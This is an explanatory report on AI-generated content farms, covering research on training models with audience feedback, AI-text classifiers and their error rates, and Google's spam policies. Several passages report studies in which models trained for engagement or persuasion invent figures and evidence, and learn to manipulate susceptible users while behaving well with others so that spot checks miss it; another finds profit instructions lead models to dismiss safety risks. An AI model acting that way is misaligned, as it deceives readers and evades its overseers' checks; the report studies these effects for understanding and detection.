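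"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. The judge looked for numbers that were not in the source article, so a false claim without numbers would pass. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The untrained model's post gave no death toll, the version trained by rejection fine-tuning correctly gave 78, and the version trained with text feedback gave 80. Perhaps the simulated readers liked posts with specific details, and a post with more numbers is more likely to contain a wrong one. Such errors would still mislead readers, but they would not mean the model had learned that false claims are popular.

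El and Zou's summary reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. The summary figures for elections come from two different models, so neither pair describes a single trained model. Results from a single model and training method also show gains alongside more deception. Llama with text feedback won 55.9% of its sales contests, and its rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. In elections it won 54.9%, and the share of its statements with invented figures rose from 5.08% to 6.41%.

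### Whether simulated readers behave like people

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests, but some of the harm disappeared. On social media, three of the four trained versions invented fewer figures than before training, while the fourth, Qwen with text feedback, rose from 2.70% to 4.79%. Populist language and misleading sales pitches increased on average with both audiences, so those findings are more robust.

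In one test, 38 paid human participants compared sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This supports the claim that the training made the pitches more attractive, but it doesn't show how buyers react when a claim turns out to be false, because the participants never received the products. A customer who ordered a silicone watch case and got a plastic one might return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou suggest that such reactions from real users could reduce the harm. They did not test the social media posts on people.

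People also checked 20 of the judge's decisions on social media posts, a small sample, and found that 18 were correct. The judge had missed invented figures in one of the ten posts it passed. If that were typical, more than 10% of all posts would contain invented figures, far above the 1.66% that the judge found in Qwen's untrained posts. Ten posts are too few to confirm either rate.

Later work gives more reason to distrust the size of simulated effects. When a news feed changed, the simulated users in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) responded in the same direction as people, but not by the same amount. Like people, they concentrated on items near the top, but probably for a different reason, because people scroll through a feed while a language model processes all of it as one long text.

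*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' attempts at popular writing with 1.17 million real answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. When models were asked for more engaging answers, they added evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among real answers to the same question, the more popular ones tended to have more emotion and memorable phrasing, while explicit reasoning was weakly and negatively correlated with popularity. A formula fitted to the models' answers did not usefully predict which real answers were popular, with correlations between −0.04 and −0.10.

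This study looked at what models write, which may differ from what they choose when simulating readers. But a farm that trained its software on simulated readers could easily end up with dull, well-argued articles that few people click. Training on real clicks would reward emotion more strongly than training on simulated readers, so El and Zou's simulation could understate the danger.

### Invented evidence in court

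*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a task where invented facts are easier to identify. The researchers had small Qwen models play the prosecutor in historical cases from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. Over three rounds, the prosecutor tried to persuade an AI juror to convict. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The score depended almost entirely on how much the juror's stated probability of conviction rose.

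The smallest model raised a sceptical juror's initial probability of 10% by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also invented more claims when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which had not been part of the training.

Several obvious remedies did little. Listing forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the models returned to those tactics as training continued. Models trained to recognize invented evidence learned to do so almost perfectly, but still used about as many misleading tactics as before. A content farm's software could therefore publish false claims even if it is very good at spotting them.

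Deducting points for each misleading tactic worked better. It cut the number of misleading tactics by more than half, but it also made the models much less persuasive than they would have been without the penalty. The best results came from combining the penalty with written guidance and examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model. An operator paid by the click would have to give up some income to use such a penalty.

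Wei and colleagues' results support El and Zou's main claim with a different task and training method, although they did not study clicks and used the same AI model as both the juror and the judge of misleading tactics. In an earlier experiment, Williams and Carroll trained models on simulated users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so a spot check of ordinary conversations could easily miss the problem. An agent that answers messages from its audience could tailor its behavior in this way, unlike an article that looks the same to every reader.

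### Three ways a farm can learn from clicks

Audience figures can change the model, its instructions, or only the operator's choice of what to publish. The experiments above mostly concern changes to the model, while the best evidence from real farms concerns the operator's publishing choices.

| Feedback loop | What the figures change | Observed in real farms? |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained on clicks | The model itself | No known case |
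| An agent that reads its statistics and adapts | The agent's notes and instructions | Partly, in Larry's TikTok account |
| An operator who keeps whatever earns | The choice of topics, headlines and sites | Yes |

Advertising companies already train models on clicks. According to *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), researchers have used predicted clicks as a reward for ad-writing software since 2019. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a system designed to get more clicks from real shoppers than human-written adverts do.

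The best-measured example is AdLlama, a model that Meta built to suggest new wordings for Facebook adverts. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on past cases where advertisers tried several texts with the same picture. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, about 3.3% of views led to a click with AdLlama, compared with 3.1% with an older model, a relative increase of 6.7%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Their main results don't cover the adverts' accuracy, so the trial can't show whether AdLlama made more false claims. Advertisers also had to approve each text, and the model learned once from old data instead of continuously.

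A farm could afford to do the same. All of El and Zou's experiments took about 75 hours on a single high-end chip, which would cost about $225 at a guessed price of $3 an hour. A lack of readers is a bigger obstacle. To reliably detect a rise from 3.1% to 3.3%, a farm would have to show each version of a headline to about 120,000 people. Most farms have far fewer readers than that, though they could still detect much larger differences.

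Larry is the clearest case of an agent adapting to its own statistics, but its owner helped choose the captions, and it promoted apps. No fully unattended farm is known to have become more popular and less truthful in this way.

An agent's instructions can also affect its judgment before it has seen any figures. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how eight models reviewed ambiguous safety reports from a fictional manufacturer. Telling them to maximize profit made them 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk, and they recommended telling the board in 60.5% of cases instead of 74.4%, though three of the models barely changed. Orders to pursue growth or efficiency had a similar effect, while an order to put safety first had almost none. An agent told to run a profitable news site might likewise decide that a doubtful story is good enough to publish, although the paper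 did not test that.

Operators who keep using whatever earns money are easy to find. Brown Brothers Media reviewed each article's traffic every week, and its sites filled up with long, repetitive headlines. Inception Point AI made more episodes about Charlie Kirk's killing after the first one drew an audience. Neither company needed to retrain a model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of research on how models exploit flawed scoring systems, reports that over-optimizing a score causes similar problems whether developers train a model on it or only use it to pick the best of several outputs.

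Low traffic makes an operator's choices less reliable. If luck causes half the variation in clicks, the correlation between clicks and value falls from 0.3 to about 0.21, and the most-clicked of 100 drafts is only about 0.53 standard deviations better than average. The operator may then draw lessons from articles that got their clicks by luck.

The three loops also need different remedies. A person can read an agent's notes and delete a bad rule, but a habit a model learned in training may carry over to other tasks and require retraining to remove. When the operator does the selecting, the model stays the same, so a developer who tests it for honesty may find nothing wrong.

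## How AI content farms are detected

Investigators therefore have to start from what a farm publishes rather than the model it uses. NewsGuard, the company that traced four of Mohamed Sawah's news sites, keeps the best-known list of AI content farms. In March 2026 it announced a joint tracking system with Pangram Labs, which makes an AI-text classifier, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage.

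### From error messages to a classifier

NewsGuard's first list, in May 2023, had 49 sites in seven languages, and some of them published 100 articles a day, as Rappler reported. They were easy to identify because each had published at least one article containing a chatbot error message, such as a refusal to complete a request. These messages are close to conclusive evidence, but they only appear on sites whose operators don't check what they publish.

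The list had 150 sites by 8 June, according to NewsGuard (2023). A later count, reported in The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages*, found 966. By March 2026 the list had reached 3,006, and NewsGuard (2026) said it was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. The July 2026 count of 3,749 mentioned earlier implies growth of fewer than 200 a month, unless that count was already out of date. The total also depends on how hard NewsGuard searches and what tools it uses, so the list's 61-fold rise since 2023 doesn't mean the number of farms has grown as much.

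Pangram's classifier now picks out news and information sites where much of the text appears to be AI-generated, and NewsGuard's analysts review the results and remove mistakes. A site has to meet three conditions to get onto the list:

- AI produces a substantial portion of its content, according to the classifier.
- The site doesn't clearly disclose this.
- An average reader would assume that people wrote the content.

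Doomscroll.FM would not qualify because it labels everything as AI-generated. The announcement doesn't define "substantial" or give the number of articles the classifier reads on each site.

*Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's public tracker by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, gives the same total of 3,006 but also requires, as a fourth condition, strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight. This condition is much harder to establish, because a classifier can't tell whether an editor approved a text. A company like Brown Brothers Media, which employed editors, could meet the first three conditions and still fail the fourth.

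The 3,006 sites include 358 that NewsGuard links to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. Those 358 sites exist to spread disinformation, so about 12% of the listed sites are not content farms in the usual sense.

### How the list reaches advertisers

An advertiser can license the list from NewsGuard or turn it on in an ad-buying platform such as The Trade Desk. The platform then doesn't bid for ad slots on listed sites.

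NewsGuard had previously found adverts from as many as 141 well-known brands on AI content farms within two months. That number doesn't measure how much the brands spent, since a brand is counted even if only one of its adverts appeared. In October 2025, a farm called News 24 falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of half-time performer. Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl. The article carried adverts from brands including Expedia, AT&T and YouTube.

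A list of known farms is always somewhat out of date. The hypothetical three-week site described earlier earned nearly all its money in the second and third weeks, so adding it to the list in the fourth would save advertisers nothing. Rocky Moss of the advertising data company Deepsee.io told Digiday that buyers using Google's exchange should instead buy slots only on sites that have appeared there consistently for more than a year. This rule would exclude the three-week site, but it would also exclude honest new publishers and would have allowed Space Daily, which has a 30-year history.

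Deepsee.io classes 221,194 domains as AI slop, up from 96,791 a year earlier. Its list is about 74 times as long as NewsGuard's was in March, but NewsGuard counts only news and information sites, and its analysts check them. Checking Deepsee.io's list by hand would take more than 55,000 hours at 15 minutes a site, so Deepsee.io has to rely mainly on software.

### What a classifier picks up

Pangram's classifier is a neural network that learns from examples. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) outlines the method, which works roughly like this:

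1. Developers collect texts that they know people wrote.
2. A language model writes a close counterpart to each one, for example on the same subject and at the same length.
3. The network learns to tell the two apart.
4. Developers look for human texts that the network still gets wrong and train it again with those and their counterparts.

Human texts and their AI-written counterparts should match in subject and length, because a network trained on human restaurant reviews and AI-written essays might only learn to recognize writing about restaurants. When the texts match, the remaining differences are mostly in wording and sentence structure.

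Another approach needs no labelled examples. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the n words of a passage the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a passage is to a language model. If the model gave every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. AI-written text tends to score low because language models usually choose words that other language models also rate as likely. Some subjects are more predictable than others, so a free program called Binoculars compares a passage's perplexity with how unlikely one model's predictions for that passage are according to another model.

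Both methods look for habits of style and don't check whether a claim is true. A text can also be predictable without being AI-generated. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports that its system, which uses Binoculars, wrongly flagged a website containing the Bible. Language models can predict the Bible very well because it appears so often in their training data.

### Error rates

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it wrongly marks as AI-written, and its miss rate is the share of AI-written texts it wrongly marks as human-written. The best way to measure the false positive rate is to run the classifier on texts from before ChatGPT's release.

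| Classifier | Human-written texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 web pages (0.01%) | 29% of non-English texts |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 scientific abstracts (0.02%) | 6.5% to 79.8% of rewritten abstracts, depending on the model |
| Pangram's free model, English-only pages | 4.5% | about 28% |
| Pangram's free model, pages in English and another language | 28.5% | not measured separately |

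The second row comes from *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026), and the other rows come from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

Pangram's commercial versions very rarely label human writing as AI-generated, at least on these texts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also tested Pangram and its rival GPTZero on 200 human-written texts, and neither made an error. That sample is small, though. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human-written texts would still make no errors on 200 of them about one time in 20.

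The share of AI-written text that the detector Pangram misses varies widely with the model that wrote it. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models rewrite abstracts from a scientific journal, and Pangram missed about one in 15 rewrites by one version and four in five by another. Rewrites by newer models were not consistently harder to catch. Pangram retired the version tested, 3.3.2, at the end of September 2026, so its current miss rates may be different.

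The accuracy figures that detector makers advertise don't show this variation. Pangram has advertised 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text, and GPTZero an average of 99.76%, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). Such figures may be accurate for the models each company tested, but they may not hold for a model released the following month. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained classifiers on one company's earlier models, detection fell from above 99% to 3.8% with a single new release.

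Adding a new classifier for every model increases false positives. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 classifiers side by side, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and flagged an abstract if any classifier flagged it. This caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. If the classifiers' errors had been independent, that rate would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%.

The classifiers also perform poorly in languages other than English. Pangram's free model missed about 64% of AI-written texts in those languages, and Binoculars missed about 85%. Visokay and colleagues had no test texts for the languages of more than half the non-English pages in their sample, so the classifiers' accuracy on those pages is unknown. This matters for a list that covers languages from Czech to Tagalog.

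Text that a person and a model wrote together is also hard to classify. On English essays and scientific texts of this kind, Pangram's free model flagged 94.2% and Binoculars 34.1%. A high rate isn't necessarily good, because a journalist who wrote a story and had AI correct the grammar might be flagged along with one who had AI write the whole story. Commercial classifiers therefore offer a "mixed" label, but it is less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that, on university admissions essays from before ChatGPT, both Pangram and GPTZero had much higher false positive rates when mixed results counted as AI use.

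Two good classifiers can disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 that it had labelled human-written. The classifiers disagreed on 118 of the 1,000 articles. In 108 of those cases, Pangram had labelled the article AI-written and GPTZero labelled it human-written. Nobody knew who had really written the articles, so the comparison can't show which classifier was right.

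### Why half the flagged sites can be innocent

Suppose there are a million websites and 1% of them are AI content farms. A classifier detects 98% of the farms and wrongly flags 1% of the other sites. It flags 9,800 of the 10,000 farms and 9,900 of the 990,000 other sites. About half of the flagged sites are not content farms, even though the classifier classifies about 99% of all sites correctly.

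This happens because innocent sites are so much more common. The share of farms among all sites is the base rate, and in general

share of flagged sites that are farms = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. With b at 1% and d at 98%, the result depends almost entirely on f:

| False positive rate | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are innocent |
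|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 44,550 | 82% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.12% | 1,188 | 11% |
| 0.02% | 198 | 2% |

The base rate matters as much, and it depends on which sites are sampled. He and Govindan classed 7.3% of a sample of 117,069 sites as mostly AI-written, and 13.6% of the sites that Bing returned for how-to questions. At a base rate of 7.3% and a false positive rate of 1%, about one flagged site in nine would be wrongly flagged, instead of one in two. But many mostly AI-written sites are not content farms, so the base rate for farms must be lower.

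### Checking 20 articles instead of one

A site usually has hundreds of articles, so a classifier can check several before the site is judged. If it wrongly flags 1% of human-written articles, and its errors are independent, it has about a 0.1% chance of flagging at least three out of 20 articles on an innocent site. In the example above, requiring three flagged articles out of 20 would reduce the number of innocent sites flagged from 9,900 to about 990. Requiring ten would almost certainly reduce it to zero. Either rule would still catch nearly every farm that publishes only AI text, since the classifier flags 98% of AI-written articles.

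But errors on the same site are not independent. The articles often share an author, a subject and a page layout, so a feature that causes one error will probably cause others. In an extreme case, the 1% false positive rate comes entirely from 1% of innocent sites on which the classifier gets every article wrong. Reading 20 articles per site would then still leave 9,900 innocent sites on the list.

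Most cases fall somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate the value of n related observations as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones, where r is the correlation between any two of them. If r is 0.3, 20 articles from one site are worth only about three from separate sites.

Visokay and colleagues found this kind of clustering on real websites and suspect that page templates were triggering the classifier. A study by He and Govindan measured how much checking extra pages helps despite the clustering. They tested their system on 10,000 English-language sites from 2014, long before ChatGPT, and on 1,172 copies of such sites in which a language model had rewritten the main text of every page. The system discards short or repetitive pages, scores the rest with Binoculars, and classifies the site by the spread of its scores.

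In nine trials out of ten, the classifier wrongly flagged up to 0.70% of the human sites and missed up to 15.2% of the AI ones when it checked one page per site. With 15 pages, these figures fell to 0.12% and 1.5%. Most of the improvement came from the first five pages. If errors on different pages of a site were independent, wrong flags would have almost disappeared by the fifteenth page, so the remaining 0.12% suggests that the classifier repeatedly misjudges pages from some sites.

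A second classifier that works differently may help more than extra articles. Pangram's free model and Binoculars both flagged the same 5,278 of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, close to the 5,422 that Visokay and colleagues expected if the two models' errors were independent. Requiring both to agree would have cut the false positive rate to 0.3%. However, based on the same study's figures, this rule would have caught only about 58% of fully AI-written English text.

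Cost limits how many sites anyone can check. Researchers He and Govindan estimate that classifying 100,000 sites costs about $300 with Binoculars and more than $100,000 with Pangram's commercial classifier. Binoculars is also becoming outdated. It flagged none of 67 sites that they made with a commercial website builder in September 2026, while their system flagged all 67 when it used Pangram.

### Evidence beyond the text

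NewsGuard's analysts make the final decision, but rereading the articles is not a good way to make it. In a 2024 Italian study, Giovanni Puccetti and colleagues took a language model trained mostly on English and trained it further on just 40,000 Italian news articles. Native speakers then struggled to tell its articles from real ones. Automatic methods did better, but they needed either the model's own word probabilities or a large collection of its output, and people investigating a farm seldom have either. Commercial classifiers no longer need these for most models, but they are still less accurate on some new ones.

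Other evidence, such as a sudden rise in output, doesn't depend on style. He and Govindan compared the number of new pages that the Internet Archive found on older sites before and after ChatGPT's release. The typical site that had switched to AI text had 2.3 times as many afterwards, while the typical site that hadn't had 0.7 times as many.

A site's subject may also change when its web address gets a new owner. CGS.org used to belong to a non-profit, the Center for Governmental Studies, and later published blog posts on topics ranging from the weather to tattoos. In 2023, the Harvard Chan School advised readers to check an outlet's "About Us" page for details of its leadership and owner. Checking it is still worthwhile, but invented biographies have made the page less informative.

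Advertising accounts, which also helped Manach to compile his list of French AI news sites, are harder to fake because the money has to reach somebody. Many advertising buyers won't purchase a slot unless the site has a public file called ads.txt, which lists the companies allowed to sell its slots and the account number for each. Exchanges publish a matching file, sellers.json, with the names behind many of those numbers. An investigator can combine them:

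1. Open the site's ads.txt file and note the account numbers marked "direct", which should belong to the site's owner or manager.
2. Search other sites' files for the same numbers.
3. Look up each number in the exchange's sellers.json file to find the name of the business that receives the money.
4. Compare that name with the site's legal notice and the registration of its address.

Unrelated sites can appear to have the same owner because they share an account number. A company that manages adverts for hundreds of small publishers may use one account for all of them.

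The largest group that He and Govindan found was 18 sites that shared one AdSense account. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. The smallest site had 8,358 posts, and together they had more than 290,000. At the 5 cents an article assumed earlier, those posts would cost about $14,500 to generate.

Investigators need other clues to detect sites without adverts. Another group of 32 nearly identical sites carried no adverts or affiliate links, but they ran on the same code and all linked to customers of a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings. Nagornov and colleagues found AutoBait easier to investigate because its code was exposed.

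### An AI-written page can have people behind it

A classifier estimates whether AI wrote a text, but it can't measure how much work a person did. Aerts (2026) reports in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* that 48% of the releases on PR Newswire in June 2026 contained AI text, about twice the share a year earlier. Aerts writes for Pangram, which has an interest in showing that AI text is common. Companies pay to distribute these releases, so in most cases somebody presumably decided what to announce and read the text before it went out, even if AI wrote some of it.

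The same is true of many websites. He and Govindan found plumbers, heating contractors and clinics among the mostly AI-written sites, often with a form for booking an appointment. These businesses probably earn far more from their services than from adverts. Other sites were hobby blogs about bird care or board games with no visible way of making money.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of web pages, and about 6% of pages on American government sites, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They also cite the newspaper study, which found AI use in roughly 9% of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025, mostly in small local papers. AI text alone doesn't show that a site runs without people, since a local reporter may have attended a council meeting and used AI to write up the notes. An investigator needs other evidence, such as articles appearing at all hours faster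 than the staff could read them.

### DoubleVerify's count of advertising requests

DoubleVerify, which exposed AutoBait, measures AI slop by the number of advertising slots offered for sale on its pages. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report that monthly advertising requests to such pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. The number of sites in the second quarter was more than five times that of a year earlier, while traffic had quadrupled. If both figures are right, traffic to the average site fell by at least a fifth.

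At the rates assumed earlier for Pushpaganda (one paid advert for every ten requests, and $2.72 per thousand paid adverts), the 834 million requests would have earned the sites about $227,000 in total that month. DoubleVerify probably sees only part of the market, so the total could be much higher. Requests can also rise without new readers if sites put more adverts on each page or reload them more often.

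DoubleVerify's tool, AI SlopStopper, looks for AI-generated content and signs of poor quality, according to Digiday. No independent test of its error rate is known. If the tool has improved since January, or the company has checked more sites, some of the increase comes from better detection. A rise this large probably reflects real growth too, especially since Deepsee.io's list more than doubled in a year.

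DoubleVerify sells AI SlopStopper through more than 30 buying platforms, including Amazon's and Yahoo's, so, like NewsGuard, Pangram and Deepsee.io, it has an interest in alarming figures. Companies that sell AI slop detection also have little reason to publicize the legitimate sites they block by mistake.

### Publishers flagged by mistake

A publisher wrongly flagged as a content farm may never find out. Suppose a local news site gets 200,000 page views a month and earns $1,000 from ads, at $5 per thousand views. If the advertisers who supply 60% of that income start using a blocklist that includes the site, it could lose up to $600 a month. The owner would see lower bids for ad space, but a weak advertising market could just as well be the cause.

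These mistakes don't affect all publishers equally. With Pangram's free model, a page that mixed English with another language was six times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in English only. A newspaper for an immigrant community might therefore be much more at risk than a national daily, although the commercial version made very few such errors. He and Govindan also traced some false positives to disclaimers at the foot of a page, which their software had treated as part of the article.

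Accusations of AI use can be hard to settle even for a single text. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award because a journalist had reported that a commercial classifier flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and the organizers had not reached a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case. The French press commission had the same difficulty with Varactu.fr.

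A writer can show drafts, notes or interview recordings, but an advertiser's software doesn't check them. NewsGuard's human review is useful because an analyst can telephone a newspaper and find out whether anyone works there. With 300 to 500 new sites a month, an analyst who spent an hour on each would need two to three months of full-time work to check a month's worth, and more if half the sites flagged by software were legitimate.

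## Google's spam rules and other platforms' limits on paying for AI content

Google can act against a content farm without proving that AI wrote its pages. Its rule on scaled content abuse applies when somebody generates many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping users", whether a freelancer or a language model wrote them. This spares Google the errors of AI-text classifiers, but Google has to judge why somebody published the pages.

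### From automation to purpose

Until March 2024, Google's equivalent rule covered automatically generated content. Rijo (2026) traces how the rule changed in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*. In April 2022, Google narrowed it to content meant to manipulate search rankings, but that month Google's John Mueller still told site owners that text from machine-learning tools broke the guidelines. In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Google announced that appropriate uses of AI were acceptable.

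In November 2023, a marketer called Jake Ward described an "SEO heist". He had taken the list of pages on Exceljet, a site with spreadsheet tutorials, and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a start-up called Causal. He claimed 3.6 million visits. Causal's traffic fell from roughly 610,000 visits in early October to 190,000 by mid-December, so this kind of success could be brief even under the old rule.

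Google announced the new rule on 5 March 2024. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that it isn't always clear whether software alone produced a low-quality page. Under the old rule, an operator could pay somebody to change a few sentences and argue that the page was not automatically generated. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of AI-written commercial blog posts, links the new rule to the same problem. Its classifier recognized unedited AI posts almost perfectly, but detection based on word choice becomes unreliable once somebody rewords the text.

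Google's examples of scaled content abuse include paraphrasing or translating other sites' articles without adding much, and spreading pages over many sites to hide how many there are. Prototype.Press paraphrased other outlets' feeds, and AutoBait put the same articles on more than 200 sites.

Rijo points out that Google has never published a number of pages or a publishing rate that counts as abuse. A limit of 100 articles a day would be easy to get around, because a farm could publish 99 on each of its sites. But without a limit, an honest publisher that uses a lot of AI can't be sure what is safe. The wording also fits some farms badly, because a made-for-advertising site that buys all its visitors doesn't need to rank in search.

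### Old addresses and borrowed reputations

Google announced two companion rules on the same day. One forbids buying an expired web address and using its old reputation to rank worthless pages, such as casino articles on a former school's site. Nieman Lab's *Google wants to redirect traffic from AI-generated spam blogs to legit websites* (2024) reports that a spammer took over the address of the Online Journalism Review in 2013 and filled it with links to their products. The stock market articles at the Clayton County Register's old address seem to be a clear case of this abuse. Brown Brothers Media is a less clear case because it bought titles that were still in business.

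The other rule, on site reputation, covers outside material that an established site hosts mainly because the site already ranks well, such as a payday lender's reviews on an educational website. Clickout Media owned the sports sites it filled with AI-generated stories, so it could argue that nothing on them came from an outsider. The scaled content rule applies to anyone who mass-produces pages for rankings, regardless of who owns the site.

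The site reputation rule caused a dispute with news publishers, many of which earn money from sponsored sections and product reviews. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google drops parasite SEO penalties in Europe under Commission mandate* that Google stopped accepting a publisher's editorial oversight as a defence in November 2024. A year later the European Commission opened an investigation because it was concerned that the rule affected a "common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). Google called the investigation misguided, and a German court had already dismissed a similar challenge.

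Google gave way on enforcement in Europe, where it faced a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that from 30 August, Google's manual penalties under this rule no longer affect what people see in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Google can still rank the pages in those countries separately from the rest of the site, so a newspaper's casino page may have to compete with other casino pages on its own merits. The change doesn't cover scaled content abuse, which Google cited when it removed large French sites from Discover in November.

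### What a penalty costs

A site that breaks the spam rules may rank lower in Google's search results or disappear from them. Google's automatic system, SpamBrain, demotes sites without notice to their owners. When a human reviewer imposes a penalty, known as a manual action, the owner gets a notice and can ask Google to reconsider.

Google's publisher rules forbid Google-served adverts on pages that break its spam rules, and since December 2024 Google has rejected adverts that lead to sites it has removed from search results by manual action. A penalised farm can therefore lose its search visitors and its AdSense income, and be unable to buy replacement visitors through Google.

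Search Engine Journal's *Google's March 2024 core update impact hundreds of websites deindexed* reports an estimate that 837 sites, which together had received 20.7 million search visits a month, lost about $446,552 in monthly advertising income. That is about $534 a month per site, or roughly $22 per thousand visits, close to the $20 that the search consultant AJ Kohn assumed for automated news sites.

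### Whether the rules worked

Google expected low-quality, unoriginal content in its search results to fall by 40%. In April 2024 it updated *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) to say that the fall was 45%. This figure includes the effects of ranking changes that began in 2022, so the fall can't all be attributed to the spam rules. Google didn't explain how it measured the fall.

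*Can Google Detect and Does it Penalize AI Content* (2024), by the classifier company Originality.ai, checked about 79,000 sites that carried adverts from three advertising managers. Of these, 1,446 had disappeared from Google despite getting search traffic the month before. Of 175 removed sites examined more closely, 151 seemed to have published some AI text, and 51 seemed to have published almost nothing else. Originality.ai did not run the same test on similar sites that survived, so the results don't show that Google was more likely to remove sites with AI text.

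AI text became more common in Google's search results after the announcement. Originality.ai's *Amount of AI Content in Google Search Results* tracks the top 20 results for 500 popular searches. The AI share was 7.43% on the day of the announcement and 19.10% in January 2025. A later Hindi version, *Google खोज परिणामों में AI सामग्री की मात्रा*, gives 17.31% for September 2025. But the rule was not meant to remove useful AI-written pages, and the tracker doesn't separate those from spam.

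Law (2026), in *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*, found that AI-heavy pages do somewhat worse than others in Google Search. Google had indexed 40% of pages with at least 80% AI text, compared with 49% of pages with little AI text. Pages with less of it also appeared in search results two to three times as often. Still, 5.3% of pages in the top three positions were entirely AI-generated.

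Law, who works for the search marketing company Ahrefs, thinks Google is reacting to poor quality rather than to AI itself. AI-heavy sites may also be newer. Marketers use "Mount AI" for sites whose traffic climbs steeply and then collapses, but Law found no sudden drop among AI-heavy pages. The study tracked pages that were still online, so it may have missed sites whose owners took them offline after a collapse.

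How well AI pages do in Google also depends on what they are compared with. Graphite's *AI-Generated Content Does Not Perform In Search* found that 14% of articles ranking in Google were AI-generated. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported that AI wrote about half of new articles, but search results also include many old pages. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, detected AI writing on 10% of English-language pages, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The 14% found in Google is therefore higher than AI's share of all pages but much lower than its share of recent ones.

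None of these studies counts content farms separately, so Google's 45% figure remains untested. Google does catch some farms. GSQi's *August 2026 Google spam update case studies* describes an AI-heavy site, built automatically from Amazon's product data, that lost much of its search visibility in that update.

### Google ranks the pages and sells the adverts

Google decides which farms people find, sells many of the adverts on them and keeps part of the money. The hypothetical three-week site described earlier earned its operator $905. If all of that came from AdSense adverts bought through Google Ads, advertisers paid about $1,330 and Google kept about $425. If Google had removed the site after the first week, it would have kept less than $3.

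Google earns money from adverts on content farms, so it has less reason to act quickly against them than a company that earns nothing from spam. If managers put slightly too little money into finding farms, that income would continue, even if nobody at Google deliberately protected a farm.

The incentive is probably weaker than the $425 suggests. A reader who doesn't land on the farm may open another page with Google's adverts, and then Google loses little. Google also earns several times as much from adverts on its own services as from those on other companies' sites, and bad search results could drive people away.

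Google says that taking part in its advertising programmes doesn't affect a site's rank, and that sites that break its spam rules can also lose their Google-served adverts. Even if Google doesn't favour sites that carry its adverts in the rankings, it could still be slow to enforce the rules against them. Its late response to Brown Brothers Media is consistent with the argument about incentives, but could also be explained by Google having too many sites to check.

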